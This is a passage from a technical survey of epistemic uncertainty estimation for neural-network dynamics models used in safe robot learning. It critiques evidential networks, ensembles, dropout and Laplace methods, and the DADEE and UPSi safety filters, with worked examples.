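| Certainty at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

If the loss is computed on the averaged prediction, it depends only on the mean of the predicted distribution. Beta(3,1) and Beta(300,100) both have mean 0.75, so they get the same score, although the second is as narrow as one would expect after about 400 tosses. If the loss is instead averaged over the predicted distribution, complete certainty at 0.75 scores best and the Bayesian answer scores much worse, so training with this loss rewards false confidence.

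The logarithmic loss is convex, so the average loss over several probabilities is never below the loss at their average. Bengs and colleagues prove that for any convex loss, the best report is a single probability held with certainty, however many tosses there have been.

The usual remedy adds a penalty for narrow distributions. It is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the report is from the uniform distribution. With the averaged logarithmic loss and a share $q$ of heads, the best report is then

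$$\text{Beta}\left(1 + \frac{q}{\lambda},\; 1 + \frac{1-q}{\lambda}\right)$$

This formula does not include the number of tosses. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the best report after 3 heads in 4 tosses is Beta(4,2), which is the Bayesian answer. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the best report is still Beta(4,2), but the Bayesian answer is Beta(301,101), and the standard deviation should have fallen from 0.178 to 0.022. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.043 in both cases, which is much too small after 4 tosses and about twice the correct value after 400.

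Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove the general version of this formula. They show that several losses with different motivations are equivalent, and all train the network towards a fixed target whose width depends on $\lambda$ and not on the amount of data. They also correct the 2022 paper, whose proofs take the differential entropy of a point mass to be zero instead of minus infinity. The 2022 result for the loss without a penalty still holds, because its proof does not use this entropy. In the formula above, the width is positive for every $\lambda$ above zero, contrary to the 2022 paper's claim that certainty remains the best report when the penalty is small enough.

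Setting $\lambda$ to 1 divided by the number of tosses gives the Bayesian answer for a single coin, but Bengs and colleagues object that this puts the amount of uncertainty under external control. A single $\lambda$ is also impractical for a dynamics model. A drone with 10,000 readings may have thousands near hovering and three near its top speed, but a $\lambda$ of 1/10,000 would make a flexible network equally confident at both. Neither the loss nor the penalty has any terms at speeds with no readings.

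The experiments in the 2022 paper use numerical optimisation to find the best report under a quadratic loss. They cover a fair coin and one that shows heads 5% of the time, with 10 to 100,000 tosses and several values of $\lambda$. The width of the report is measured by its entropy, which is 0 for certainty and 9.967 for the uniform distribution. With $\lambda = 0$ or $0.00001$, the entropy was zero in every case. After 10 tosses of the fair coin, the entropy was 7.382 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 9.958 with $\lambda = 10$. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore largely determined the reported uncertainty when data were scarce.

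The same results contradict the paper's statement that uncertainty does not decrease as the sample grows. With $\lambda = 10$, the entropy for the fair coin falls from 8.190 after 1,000 tosses to 6.530 after 10,000 and 4.870 after 100,000. This means the standard deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, as it should. These figures fit a loss that adds the penalty once for the whole data set, not the printed loss, which applies it to every toss. The experiments are still good evidence that $\lambda$ sets the scale of the uncertainty.

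### Why a different loss does not help

Perhaps a cleverer loss would reward the right width. There is a short argument against this. Suppose an engineer's beliefs about a coin have the form of a distribution $Q$ with mean $m$. If she reports a distribution $R$, her expected loss on the next toss is

$$m\,L(R,\text{heads}) + (1-m)\,L(R,\text{tails})$$

An engineer's expected loss depends on her beliefs only through their mean, $m$. An engineer who believes Beta(3,1) and one who believes Beta(300,100) therefore have the same expected loss for every possible report, so the same reports are best for both. Because their truthful reports differ, no loss that compares a report with single outcomes can make the truthful report uniquely best for each engineer.

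In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) aimed for a stronger result, covering both classification and regression. They say that, under certain conditions on the loss, a truthful report cannot be guaranteed to be among the best. This claim is too strong, because a quadratic score of the averaged prediction meets one of their sets of conditions for a coin, and under that score a truthful report always ties for best with every other report that has the same mean. The simpler argument is enough to show that the loss does not determine the width. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and requires a prior, which influences the answer.

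Testing a network after training can also fail to show whether its uncertainty is correct. For example, suppose a bag holds identical-looking coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. One network assigns every coin a heads probability of 0.5 with complete certainty, while a second gives equal weight to 0.9 and 0.1. The second is correct, but both predict a 50% chance of heads on the first toss of any coin, so tossing each coin once cannot distinguish them.

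Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test called epistemic calibration. Among all inputs for which a model reports the same distribution over probabilities, the observed frequency must equal that distribution's mean. The reported variance then equals the average squared distance between probabilities drawn from the distribution and the observed frequency. The test is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs only by their predicted probability. But both networks pass it on the bag of coins, including the wrongly certain one, for which the variance and the squared distance are both zero. Hoarau proves that if a model passes, the spread of its distribution gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives.

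### Tests of evidential networks

Networks that output a distribution over distributions are called evidential networks, because their outputs act as counts of evidence. The regression version matters most for dynamics models. Alexander Amini and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as deep evidential regression. The network has four outputs, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The predicted value is $\gamma$, the noise variance is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, and the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by $\nu$.

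The main term of the loss scores the averaged prediction, a bell-shaped Student's t-distribution that depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through the product $\beta(1 + 1/\nu)$. With $\alpha = 2$, the pairs $\nu = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\nu = 99$, $\beta = 0.99$ both make this product 1, so they give the same prediction and the same main loss term for every outcome, but the epistemic variance is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. The loss also includes a penalty, which multiplies the size of the prediction error by $2\nu + \alpha$. For a given prediction, this penalty is smallest as $\nu$ approaches zero, however many readings there are, and in that limit nearly all the variance counts as epistemic.

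Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that this ambiguity also affects evidential networks for classification. To test whether the networks express the right amount of uncertainty, they used as a standard the spread of predictions one would get by collecting the training data many times and training an ordinary network on each set. This standard is reasonable for variation due to limited data, but it would miss an error that all the ordinary networks share.

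In one experiment, the probability of a positive outcome varied smoothly with a single input $x$. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, but the test inputs covered 0 to 1. The reference spread came from 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a different training set. An evidential network trained on the averaged loss showed almost no uncertainty. Adding a penalty widened its intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. When the loss was computed on the averaged prediction instead, two runs on the same data could give very different uncertainty. Changing $\lambda$ over a wide range did not bring the networks much closer to the reference.

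Shen and colleagues repeated the test on standard image sets, with training sets of different sizes. As the training set grew, the networks became more accurate but their epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) report that the uncertainty mostly did fall with more data, with some clear exceptions. They also varied the size of the network, expecting larger networks to be less certain because they can fit the same data with more functions. Instead, uncertainty fell as network size increased for evidential networks, ensembles and a method based on dropout. They attribute this to poor approximations of the Bayesian posterior.

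Even so, evidential networks are often good at recognising inputs unlike the training data. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them to an existing detection method that trains one number to be large on familiar inputs and small on unfamiliar ones. In their tests, detection improved as $\lambda$ fell. But lowering $\lambda$ also reduces the reported epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs, even when the data are unchanged, so good detection does not mean that the size of the uncertainty is right.

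Jürgens and colleagues similarly say that such tasks need only relative uncertainty. In safe learning, a planner choosing the most informative state to visit needs only a ranking, which an evidential network might provide. A safety margin, however, needs a number in the units of the state. If every reported standard deviation is a tenth of its correct value, the ranking doesn't change, but the margins are ten times too small.

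Researchers were still using evidential networks in 2026, with reservations. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), on how people click on search results, trains one but acknowledges that in theory the optimisation does not lead to the right distribution. It uses a penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, and treats the result as a useful proxy. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) says that these networks lack principled foundations. It proposes a training objective based on possibility theory, an alternative to probability for describing incomplete knowledge.

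### Confidence far from the data

The mathematics of ReLU networks, a common type, makes them confident far from the data. Each internal unit applies the function $\max(0,z)$, so the network's output is piecewise linear in its input. Along a straight line away from the data, every output eventually stops bending and changes at a constant rate.

In 2019 Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf showed that a piecewise-linear classifier can give a class a probability near 1 even when the input resembles nothing in the training set. The classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between scores. Far from the data, these differences grow in proportion to distance, except in special cases where two scores change at the same rate, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.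 For example, if two classes have equal scores at the start of the last linear region and the scores move apart by 0.5 per unit of distance, the leading class has a probability of 0.73 after 2 units and 0.993 after 10.

The result carries over to regression only in part. A regression network has no softmax function, and its predicted mean continues along a straight line without any measure of confidence. A network with a variance output usually predicts the logarithm of the variance, to keep the variance positive. Far from the data this logarithm also follows a straight line, so the variance grows or shrinks exponentially. If the variance is 0.01 at the edge of the data and its logarithm falls by 0.5 per unit of distance, the standard deviation ten units out is 0.008. If the logarithm rises at the same rate, the standard deviation there is 1.2. The noise near the edge of the data largely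 determines whether the variance grows or shrinks, and that noise need not be related to the prediction error further out.

So a regression network's confidence far from the training data is better described as arbitrary than as always too high. The theorem also concerns the limit of very large distances, whereas a robot's position and speed are bounded. For safe learning, a gap like the one in the drone's data is a more realistic danger, and the theorem does not cover it.

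### The posterior over weights

There is a standard definition of a network's epistemic uncertainty. The engineer chooses a prior distribution over the weights $w$ and updates it on the data $D$ with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w)\,p(D \mid w)$$

Each set of weights defines a function. Many functions fit the drone's data about equally well but disagree in the gap between 2 and 6 metres per second. The variance of their predictions is the epistemic variance.

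Ordinary training returns one set of weights. If the loss includes a suitable penalty on large weights, this set is close to a peak of the posterior, but the peak's location does not show how widely the posterior spreads around it. An example is the model $y = wx$ with a standard normal prior on $w$, noise variance 0.01 and one reading, $y = 1$ at $x = 1$. The posterior for $w$ has a mean of 0.990 and a standard deviation of 0.0995, but training returns only the mean.

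For this model, computing the standard deviation takes one more line of arithmetic. For a network with a million weights, even a normal approximation to the posterior needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, which take 8 terabytes in double precision. The true posterior also has many separate peaks. Ensembles, dropout and Laplace methods are attempts to get a useful estimate of uncertainty without the full calculation.

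The calculation becomes exact in one case, when the network is infinitely wide. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that if a network with one hidden layer has independent random weights of a suitable size, the function it computes approaches a draw from a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. In 2018 Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, and separately Alexander Matthews and colleagues, extended this to deep networks. The architecture determines the kernel, and the formula for the posterior covariance then gives the network's epistemic uncertainty.

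This is a serious objection to the idea that networks inherently lack a measure of uncertainty. It also qualifies Fellaji and colleagues' expectation about network size, because with this choice of prior the uncertainty approaches a limit as the network widens and need not keep growing. But an engineer who uses the formula is doing Gaussian-process regression, so the method takes just as much computation and depends just as much on the prior.

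Training a very wide network produces a single function, without the posterior variance that a Gaussian process provides. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that, in an infinite-width limit, training by gradient descent amounts to regression with a fixed kernel. Repeating the training from many random starting weights gives varying results, but Jaehoon Lee, Lechao Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that the distribution of these results is generally not the Bayesian posterior.

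### Ways around the argument

The argument about the loss has assumptions, and several methods escape it by changing one of them.

Moksh Jain, Salem Lahlou and colleagues proposed direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), which trains a second network to predict the first one's errors. Once the first network is fixed, its average squared error at each input depends only on that input, so a second network can learn it with an ordinary loss. If the squared error on new readings in some region averages 0.05 and the noise variance is 0.01, subtracting the noise leaves 0.04. The first network's prediction is therefore off by about 0.2, the square root of 0.04.

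The second network needs readings that the first did not train on, and a gap in the data has none. DEUP partly compensates by giving the second network extra inputs, such as an estimate of how densely the training data cover the area around $x$. The second network can then learn that errors tend to be larger where data are sparse, and apply this to places with no data. This assumes that the pattern continues there, which a robot can test only by going there. The errors also change whenever the first network is retrained, so the second network is always slightly out of date.

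Another approach, described in *Experts Don't Cheat* by Daniel Johnson, Daniel Tarlow and colleagues (2024), is to train a model on two independent outcomes for each input. In the bag of coins, two tosses of the same coin both show heads 41% of the time, compared with 25% if every coin were fair. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the probability of heads across the coins. Pairs of tosses therefore distinguish between the two networks that single tosses could not separate. The impossibility argument does not apply because it assumes that the loss compares each report with one outcome.

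For a robot, the equivalent of two tosses is applying the same input twice from the same state. This is easy in a simulator but hard on a real drone, which can't return to exactly the same position and velocity. The resulting guarantee also holds only on average, over inputs like those in the training set. It does not cover a state from which the robot has never collected a pair.

In 2022, Jakob Heiss, Jakob Weissteiner and colleagues published NOMU (neural optimization-based model uncertainty), which changes the loss. The network outputs an uncertainty $r(x)$ along with its prediction, and the loss adds two terms to the squared prediction error. One keeps $r$ small at the training inputs. The other, proportional to the average of $\exp(-c\,r(x))$ over the whole input space, pushes $r$ up everywhere else. In the drone example, the loss now includes a term for a speed of 4.

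This loss produces the qualitative behaviour that a variance output lacks, because it does not train $r$ to predict outcomes. The engineer still has to choose the constant $c$, the weights of the terms and the smoothness of the network, which determine how quickly $r$ rises between readings, much as the length scale does for a Gaussian process. The loss does not set the scale of $r$, so she also has to choose a factor to multiply it by. If she believes the function may change sharply between two readings, she cannot determine the factor from those readings.

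The argument also assumes that the network's only input is $x$. In 2022 Samuel Müller, Noah Hollmann and colleagues trained networks that take both a data set and a new $x$ as input. They generated many artificial training tasks from a prior and used an ordinary logarithmic loss. The minimiser of this loss is the distribution of $y$ given $x$ and the data set, which is the Bayesian prediction under that prior. This distribution is wide when the data set has no readings near $x$. The method is perhaps the clearest exception to the claim that an ordinary loss cannot teach epistemic uncertainty. It works because the amount of data varies between training tasks, but its predictions are trustworthy only to the extent that the artificial tasks resemble the real system.

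### Which reading is correct

A neural network is usually trained on single outcomes from one system with an ordinary prediction loss. It can output a variance, but none of its outputs is trained to match epistemic uncertainty, so the width it predicts where data are missing is a by-product of the architecture and the optimiser. Some other training methods can make an output grow in those regions.

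Least squares, like network training, fits the weights of a linear model without producing a variance. The variance comes from a separate formula, which needs a noise variance and usually a prior. Zhou and colleagues have such a formula for their linear model and use its matrix to guide exploration, but not to set the safety margin. A Gaussian process also gets its variance from a prior and a formula, with the advantage that the formula is exact and often practical to compute. The corresponding calculation for a deep network is intractable, but an engineer can still add an approximate estimate, so the word "directly" is important in the claim. The claim alone is no reason to abandon margins that depend on the model class.

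## Uncertainty estimates added to neural dynamics models

Most of the less computationally demanding substitutes for the exact posterior over a network's weights estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread of several predictions for the same input. This spread can serve as a safety margin only if it grows where data are missing and a known multiple of it bounds the error.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed ensembles in which each network outputs a mean and a variance. Kurtland Chua and colleagues used these ensembles as dynamics models in 2018, and their planner learned simulated control tasks in far fewer trials than model-free methods needed. Such ensembles have since become common in model-based reinforcement learning.

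*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes the usual way to estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the data. The networks' predicted variances estimate the noise, and the disagreement between their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

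Suppose two members predict 1.0 and 1.4, each with a noise variance of 0.04. Each prediction is 0.2 away from their average of 1.2, so the variance from disagreement is also 0.04, and the total variance is 0.08. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the largest distance between any two predictions, here 0.4, and cuts off a simulated trajectory when this distance exceeds a threshold. Without the cut-off, the method did worse than its baseline on a simulated robot arm. Another common measure, listed in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), is the largest variance output by any member. In this example it is 0.04, and it would still be 0.04 if the members predicted 1.0 and 5.0 with the same noise variances.

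Members usually disagree where data are missing, because they start from different random weights and train on different samples, but the training loss does not require them to. They fail to disagree, for example, in the model $y = wx$ from the previous section. With a standard normal prior on $w$, noise variance 0.01 and one reading, $y = 1$ at $x = 1$, the posterior standard deviation of the prediction at $x = 10$ is 0.995. But the loss has only one minimum, so every member reaches $w = 0.990$ from any starting weight, and the disagreement is zero everywhere.

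Tim Pearce and colleagues introduced anchored ensembles, which deal with this by drawing a set of weights, called the anchor, from the prior for each member and penalising the member for moving away from it. In the example, a member with anchor $a$ ends at $w = (100 + a)/101$. The members' weights have a standard deviation of 0.0099, a tenth of the correct value, because every member is trained on the same noisy reading. A weight that the data do not affect stays at its anchor and keeps the full prior spread, so in this linear case anchoring underestimates uncertainty only where there are data.

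Another option is to train the network to have high uncertainty away from the data. Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* that safe learning needs predictions that contain the true next state with high probability, which is hard to achieve with most neural networks. Their loss pulls the network's variance at artificial background inputs towards a maximum that the engineer sets, as she would set the prior variance of a Gaussian process.

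An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one network, both in training and in prediction. The computation needed for a prediction does not depend on the number of readings, as it does with an exact Gaussian process.

### Dropout, Laplace and last-layer methods

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions. Running the network several times on the same input then gives a range of results, and their spread serves as an estimate of uncertainty. This method requires training and storing only one network.

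The spread of dropout predictions depends heavily on settings unrelated to the amount of data. Suppose one unit predicts a value that is always 1, and dropout switches it off 20% of the time. After training with squared error, the prediction is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The standard deviation is 0.4, whether the training data contained ten readings or ten thousand. If 100 units contribute equally to the prediction, the standard deviation is about 0.05. A scaling factor that is right for one network can therefore be wrong for a wider one.

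The Laplace method starts from the trained weights and approximates the posterior around them with a normal distribution. Where the loss curves sharply as a weight changes, the data determine that weight well. If $H$ is the matrix of these curvatures, including the prior's contribution, and $J(x)$ lists how much the prediction at $x$ changes with each weight, the variance of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2(x) = J(x)^T H^{-1} J(x)$$

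For $y = wx$, the curvature is $1/0.01 + 1 = 101$, which gives the exact standard deviation of 0.0995 at $x = 1$. For a deep network, the formula covers only one peak of the posterior, and the full matrix is too large to store.

Last-layer methods avoid the large matrix by treating every layer except the last as fixed. The last hidden layer then supplies a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the output is a linear function of them. For noise variance $s^2$ and a prior variance $p^2$ for each weight, Bayesian linear regression gives

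$$\sigma^2(x) = \phi(x)^T\Big(\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^T + \frac{1}{p^2}I\Big)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

With 100 features this takes a 100 × 100 matrix, however many readings there are. Far from the data, ReLU features generally grow in proportion to distance, and so does the standard deviation. The standard deviation need not grow in a gap between readings. If the features at a speed of 4 metres per second are nearly the same as at 2, the standard deviation is nearly the same at both speeds, even if the drone has never flown at 4. The variance can also vanish everywhere once the readings outnumber the features, as it can with random Fourier features.

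### A comparison on a wheeled robot

*DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024) compared these methods first on a curve with one input and then in a robot's safety filter. For the curve, small networks were trained on 513 noisy readings of $x^3/5 - x$ with $|x|$ between 0.75 and 2.5, then tested on $x$ from −3 to 3. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between the intervals' stated and actual coverage over many stated levels, where 0 is a perfect score.

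| Method | Where there were readings | Elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.069 | 0.152 | 0.097 |
| Dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 | 0.373 |
| Laplace | 0.386 | 0.263 | 0.336 |
| Ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 | 0.516 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 | 0.371 |
| Error-predicting network | 0.067 | 0.238 | 0.133 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.069 |

DADEE trains an anchored ensemble, then trains a network to predict the ensemble's squared errors, and adds that network's output to the ensemble's disagreement. The error-predicting network is a version of DEUP from the previous section.

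The ensembles did badly near the readings mainly because their members had no variance output, so their intervals left out the noise. Their predictions were good, with an average squared error of 0.097, of which the noise accounts for 0.083. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against ensembles of mean-and-variance networks. It is also an easy test of behaviour away from data, since no test input was more than 0.75 from the training ranges.

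The full Laplace method used 523 kilobytes for a network with only 361 weights, compared with 7 kilobytes for the five-member ensemble. Ataei and Dhiman consider it unsuitable for online learning because its matrix must be recomputed after each round of training. Dropout's variance changes at random each time the network runs. They reduce this variation by keeping the same units switched off for all predictions.

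A simulated four-wheeled Husky robot had to circle a couch without hitting it or the walls while learning its own dynamics. The filter required each barrier condition to hold with probability $p$, using a margin that was a multiple of the estimated standard deviation. The table shows the share of failures among the steps at which a barrier condition restricted the robot.

| Method | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.9$ |
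|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 8.9% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Anchored ensemble | 5.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Error-predicting network | 21.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| DADEE | 4.4% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Ataei and Dhiman call DADEE the safest method, but the anchored ensemble had fewer failures at 0.6 and 0.7. The differences are small, and each figure comes from only 20 circuits of the couch.

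In the first column, $p = 0.5$ makes the multiple zero, so no method has a margin. A baseline that ignored uncertainty failed at 24.2% of steps. The error-predicting network, which also relies on a single network's prediction, had a similar failure rate, but DADEE failed at 4.4%. The margin cannot explain this gap, and the most likely reason is that averaging several networks gives better predictions. The margin still helped, because raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced DADEE's failures by a factor of about 15.

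When no input satisfied the filter, the researchers retrained the network and, if that failed, scaled down the uncertainty estimate until some input passed. This scaling reduces the margin when the estimate is largest. The controller was also slow, taking about 0.4 seconds per control step on a desktop computer.

### The Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter

Whereas DADEE adds ensemble disagreement to the margin, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit where the controller may plan. The paper's filter, UPSi, takes an action proposed by a reinforcement learner and looks for a multi-step plan whose first action is as close to that one as possible. The plan must respect the safety limits, end in a set where the system can remain safe, and stay where the ensemble's members agree.

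For one state variable and $E$ members with means $\mu_i$ and noise variances $s_i^2$, UPSi computes

$$\bar s^2 = \Big(\frac{1}{E}\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{\bar s^2}{E}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{s_i^2}$$

$$D = \frac{1}{E}\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2, \qquad G = \frac{\bar s^2}{\bar s^2 + D}$$

The fused noise variance $\bar s^2$ is an average that gives smaller variances more weight, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the predictions with the same weights. $D$ is the disagreement among the members. The ratio $G$ is the share of the total variance that comes from noise. It is 1 when all the members agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Frauenknecht and colleagues call $G$ the Kalman gain, after the Kalman filter, a standard method of combining uncertain estimates.

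For the members that predict 1.0 and 1.4, both $\bar s^2$ and $D$ are 0.04, so $G = 0.04/0.08 = 0.5$. UPSi allows planning only in the certain set, which contains the combinations of state and input where $G$ is at least a threshold $\xi$. The experiments used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, so a plan could not pass through this point. With the same noise, the point would be in the certain set only if the two predictions differed by at most 0.26 for $\xi = 0.7$, or 0.13 for $\xi = 0.9$.

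This measure depends on the noise. If the noise variance were 0.36 instead of 0.04, the same two predictions would give a ratio of 0.9 and pass, although the model would contain no more information about the system.

With several state variables, $G$ is a matrix and the test uses the average of its diagonal, which can hide a serious disagreement about one variable. The cart and pole has four variables and a threshold of 0.7. If the members agree perfectly on three of them and disagree without limit on the fourth, the average is still at least 0.75. For a drone with 12 variables and a threshold of 0.9, the average is at least 0.917 if the members agree perfectly on all but one. In both cases, the state would count as certain even if the remaining variable were a safety-critical angle. A separate threshold for each variable would prevent this.

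Inside the certain set, UPSi surrounds the planned path with a tube that should contain every state the noise could lead to. With one state variable and no corrective feedback, the tube's radius is zero at the current state and then follows

$$r_{n+1} = |F|\,r_n + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar s + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell_F r_n^2 + \ell_s\sqrt{\epsilon}\,r_n$$

$F$ is the slope of the average prediction with respect to the state, and $\epsilon$ sets how much noise the tube must cover. The last two terms use Lipschitz constants $\ell_F$ and $\ell_s$ to allow for changes in the slope and noise level across the tube. With more variables, the tube consists of ellipsoids, as in Koller and colleagues' method, but it covers only noise, not the model's error, so the disagreement $D$ does not appear in it. The proof instead assumes that the average prediction is exact inside the certain set.

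The whole tube has to lie in the certain set, so UPSi needs an allowance for how quickly $G$ can fall away from the planned path. (The printed condition checks a ball around the path whose radius is the tube's size times the Lipschitz constant of $G$. If that constant is below 1, the ball is too small. Raising the threshold by the same amount would be correct.)

### Experiments with UPSi

One experiment tested the tube formula on a cart and pole. The researchers trained an ensemble of five networks on plentiful data and supplied the true noise bound and Lipschitz constants. All 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the tube. This is good evidence for the tube's geometry, but the ensemble was accurate to begin with, and the experiment assumed that the states were in the certain set.

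The learning experiments used a much simpler version of the method, with a tube that adds variances instead of radii. If $F = 1$, the noise standard deviation is 0.02 and $\epsilon = 9$, the radius after ten steps is 0.19 by this rule and at least 0.60 by the rigorous one. The filter checked certainty only along the planned path and used no feedback to limit the tube's growth. Its constraints were soft, so the solver could violate a limit at a high penalty. If the solver found no plan, the system followed the previous one, and if that ran out, it applied the learner's action unfiltered. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

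They also chose $\epsilon$ by trying several values. For the drone, the tube was meant to contain the state at each step with a probability of only 40%. This low probability is less of a concern because the safety limits apply to two angles, and for a single variable the tube extends 3.2 standard deviations each way, compared with only 1.6 for the pendulum.

The benchmark tasks were to swing up a pendulum while avoiding a range of angles, move a cart and pole one metre to the side, and raise a drone half a metre without tilting it more than 10 degrees. UPSi filtered the actions of MBPO, a method that trains a controller on simulated trajectories from an ensemble. The baselines were MBPO alone; SAC, which learns without a model; and MBPO with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter from *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) by Sven Gronauer and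 colleagues.

UPSi had fewer violations than XMPSC, with the largest improvements on the cart-pole and drone tasks, and its returns were on par with those of every comparison method. Frauenknecht and colleagues plot the violations and returns as curves averaged over eight runs, without printing the counts. The numbers they do print describe the filter's behaviour. The ranges in the table span the lowest to the highest run.

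| Task | State variables | Training steps without a plan, UPSi | Training steps without a plan, XMPSC | Actions UPSi changed after training | Seconds per UPSi plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11 (0.04%) | 142 (0.56%) | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 382 (0.75%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 |
| Drone | 12 | 430 (0.42%) | 664 (0.65%) | 81–100% | 10–26 |

Whether a step had a plan does not show whether it was safe, because a missing plan is not itself a safety violation and the constraints were soft, so a plan could violate them. The filter took 10 to 26 seconds per plan, which is far too slow for a real drone. It also changed at least four in five of the drone's actions, although many of these changes may have been small.

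The ensemble started with 8,192 readings for each of the two smaller tasks and 65,536 for the drone, compared with 25 for Koller and colleagues' Gaussian process. Safely collecting 65,536 readings already requires solving much of the early exploration problem.

Frauenknecht and colleagues think XMPSC did worse because it lets the planner exploit regions where the model is wrong. This is plausible, and the result on the simulated robot arm supports it. But UPSi also differs from XMPSC in its tubes, its solver and its final safe set, and there is no run of UPSi without the certainty constraint to isolate that constraint's effect.

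### Members that agree and are wrong

UPSi's proof depends on two assumptions about the certain set, one of which is that no member understates the noise. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that a suitable starting value for the variance outputs can enforce this. A large starting value helps, but training then lowers the variance towards the squared error on the training readings, which is too small if the network has fitted their noise.

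The fused variance is sensitive to this error because it gives more weight to small values. If four members predict a noise variance of 0.04 and a fifth predicts 0.0004, the fused variance is 0.0019, and the radius added at each step is about a fifth of what it should be. The ratio gives some protection, since a smaller noise variance lowers it for the same disagreement. But if the members agree, the ratio remains high and the tube is too narrow.

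The other assumption is that the model's bias is negligible, so its average prediction equals the true average outcome. This assumption matters more, because the certain set is defined only by the members' outputs, so an ensemble can meet the definition without being accurate. Each member's prediction is the true value plus a shared error $b$ and an individual error $d_i$. The disagreement measures the spread of the $d_i$ and is unaffected by $b$. Training more members averages out the individual errors but leaves $b$ unchanged.

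Suppose two members predict 1.00 and 1.02, again with noise variances of 0.04. The disagreement is 0.0001 and the ratio is 0.998, which passes every threshold used in the experiments. If the true average is 1.5, the model is off by about 2.4 noise standard deviations, and the test cannot detect this error.

Ensemble members share errors because they have the same architecture, training method and source of data. For example, if every training flight began with a full battery and the battery's voltage isn't an input, every member will overestimate the thrust when the battery is low. The position and velocity still resemble the training data, so nothing makes the members' predictions diverge. If the drag changes abruptly in a gap in the data, networks that all interpolate smoothly will also all miss the change.

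Even a small bias matters over several steps. With $\xi = 0.9$ and one state variable, UPSi permits a disagreement of up to a third of the noise standard deviation. If the average prediction is off by this much in the same direction at each of ten steps, and errors carry forward unchanged, the total error is 3.3 noise standard deviations. With the pendulum's settings, the simplified tube's radius after ten steps is 4.9 noise standard deviations, so the bias alone equals two thirds of the radius.

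Frauenknecht and colleagues say that the bias assumption typically holds if the networks are large enough to represent the dynamics. Sufficient capacity removes one source of shared error, but the networks can still share errors caused by missing inputs or gaps in the data. As validation, they cite *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an overlapping group of authors. Their own experiments include no case in which the networks agree and are wrong. The reduction in violations suggests that agreement was a useful guide on three simulated tasks in which the state contained everything the model needed. A real robot's state may lack some of that information.

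Ensembles with more varied members might help. The XMPSC paper reports that adding an inaccurate physics model to the networks reduced constraint violations by an order of magnitude without lowering the reward. This may be because a physics model makes different mistakes from a network, so the two disagree where the networks alone would agree. Camera-based systems have a related problem. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that safety filters built on learned world models can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe.

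### Deep kernels

For an ordinary kernel $k$ and a feature network $\psi$, the deep kernel is

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k(\psi(x),\psi(x'))$$

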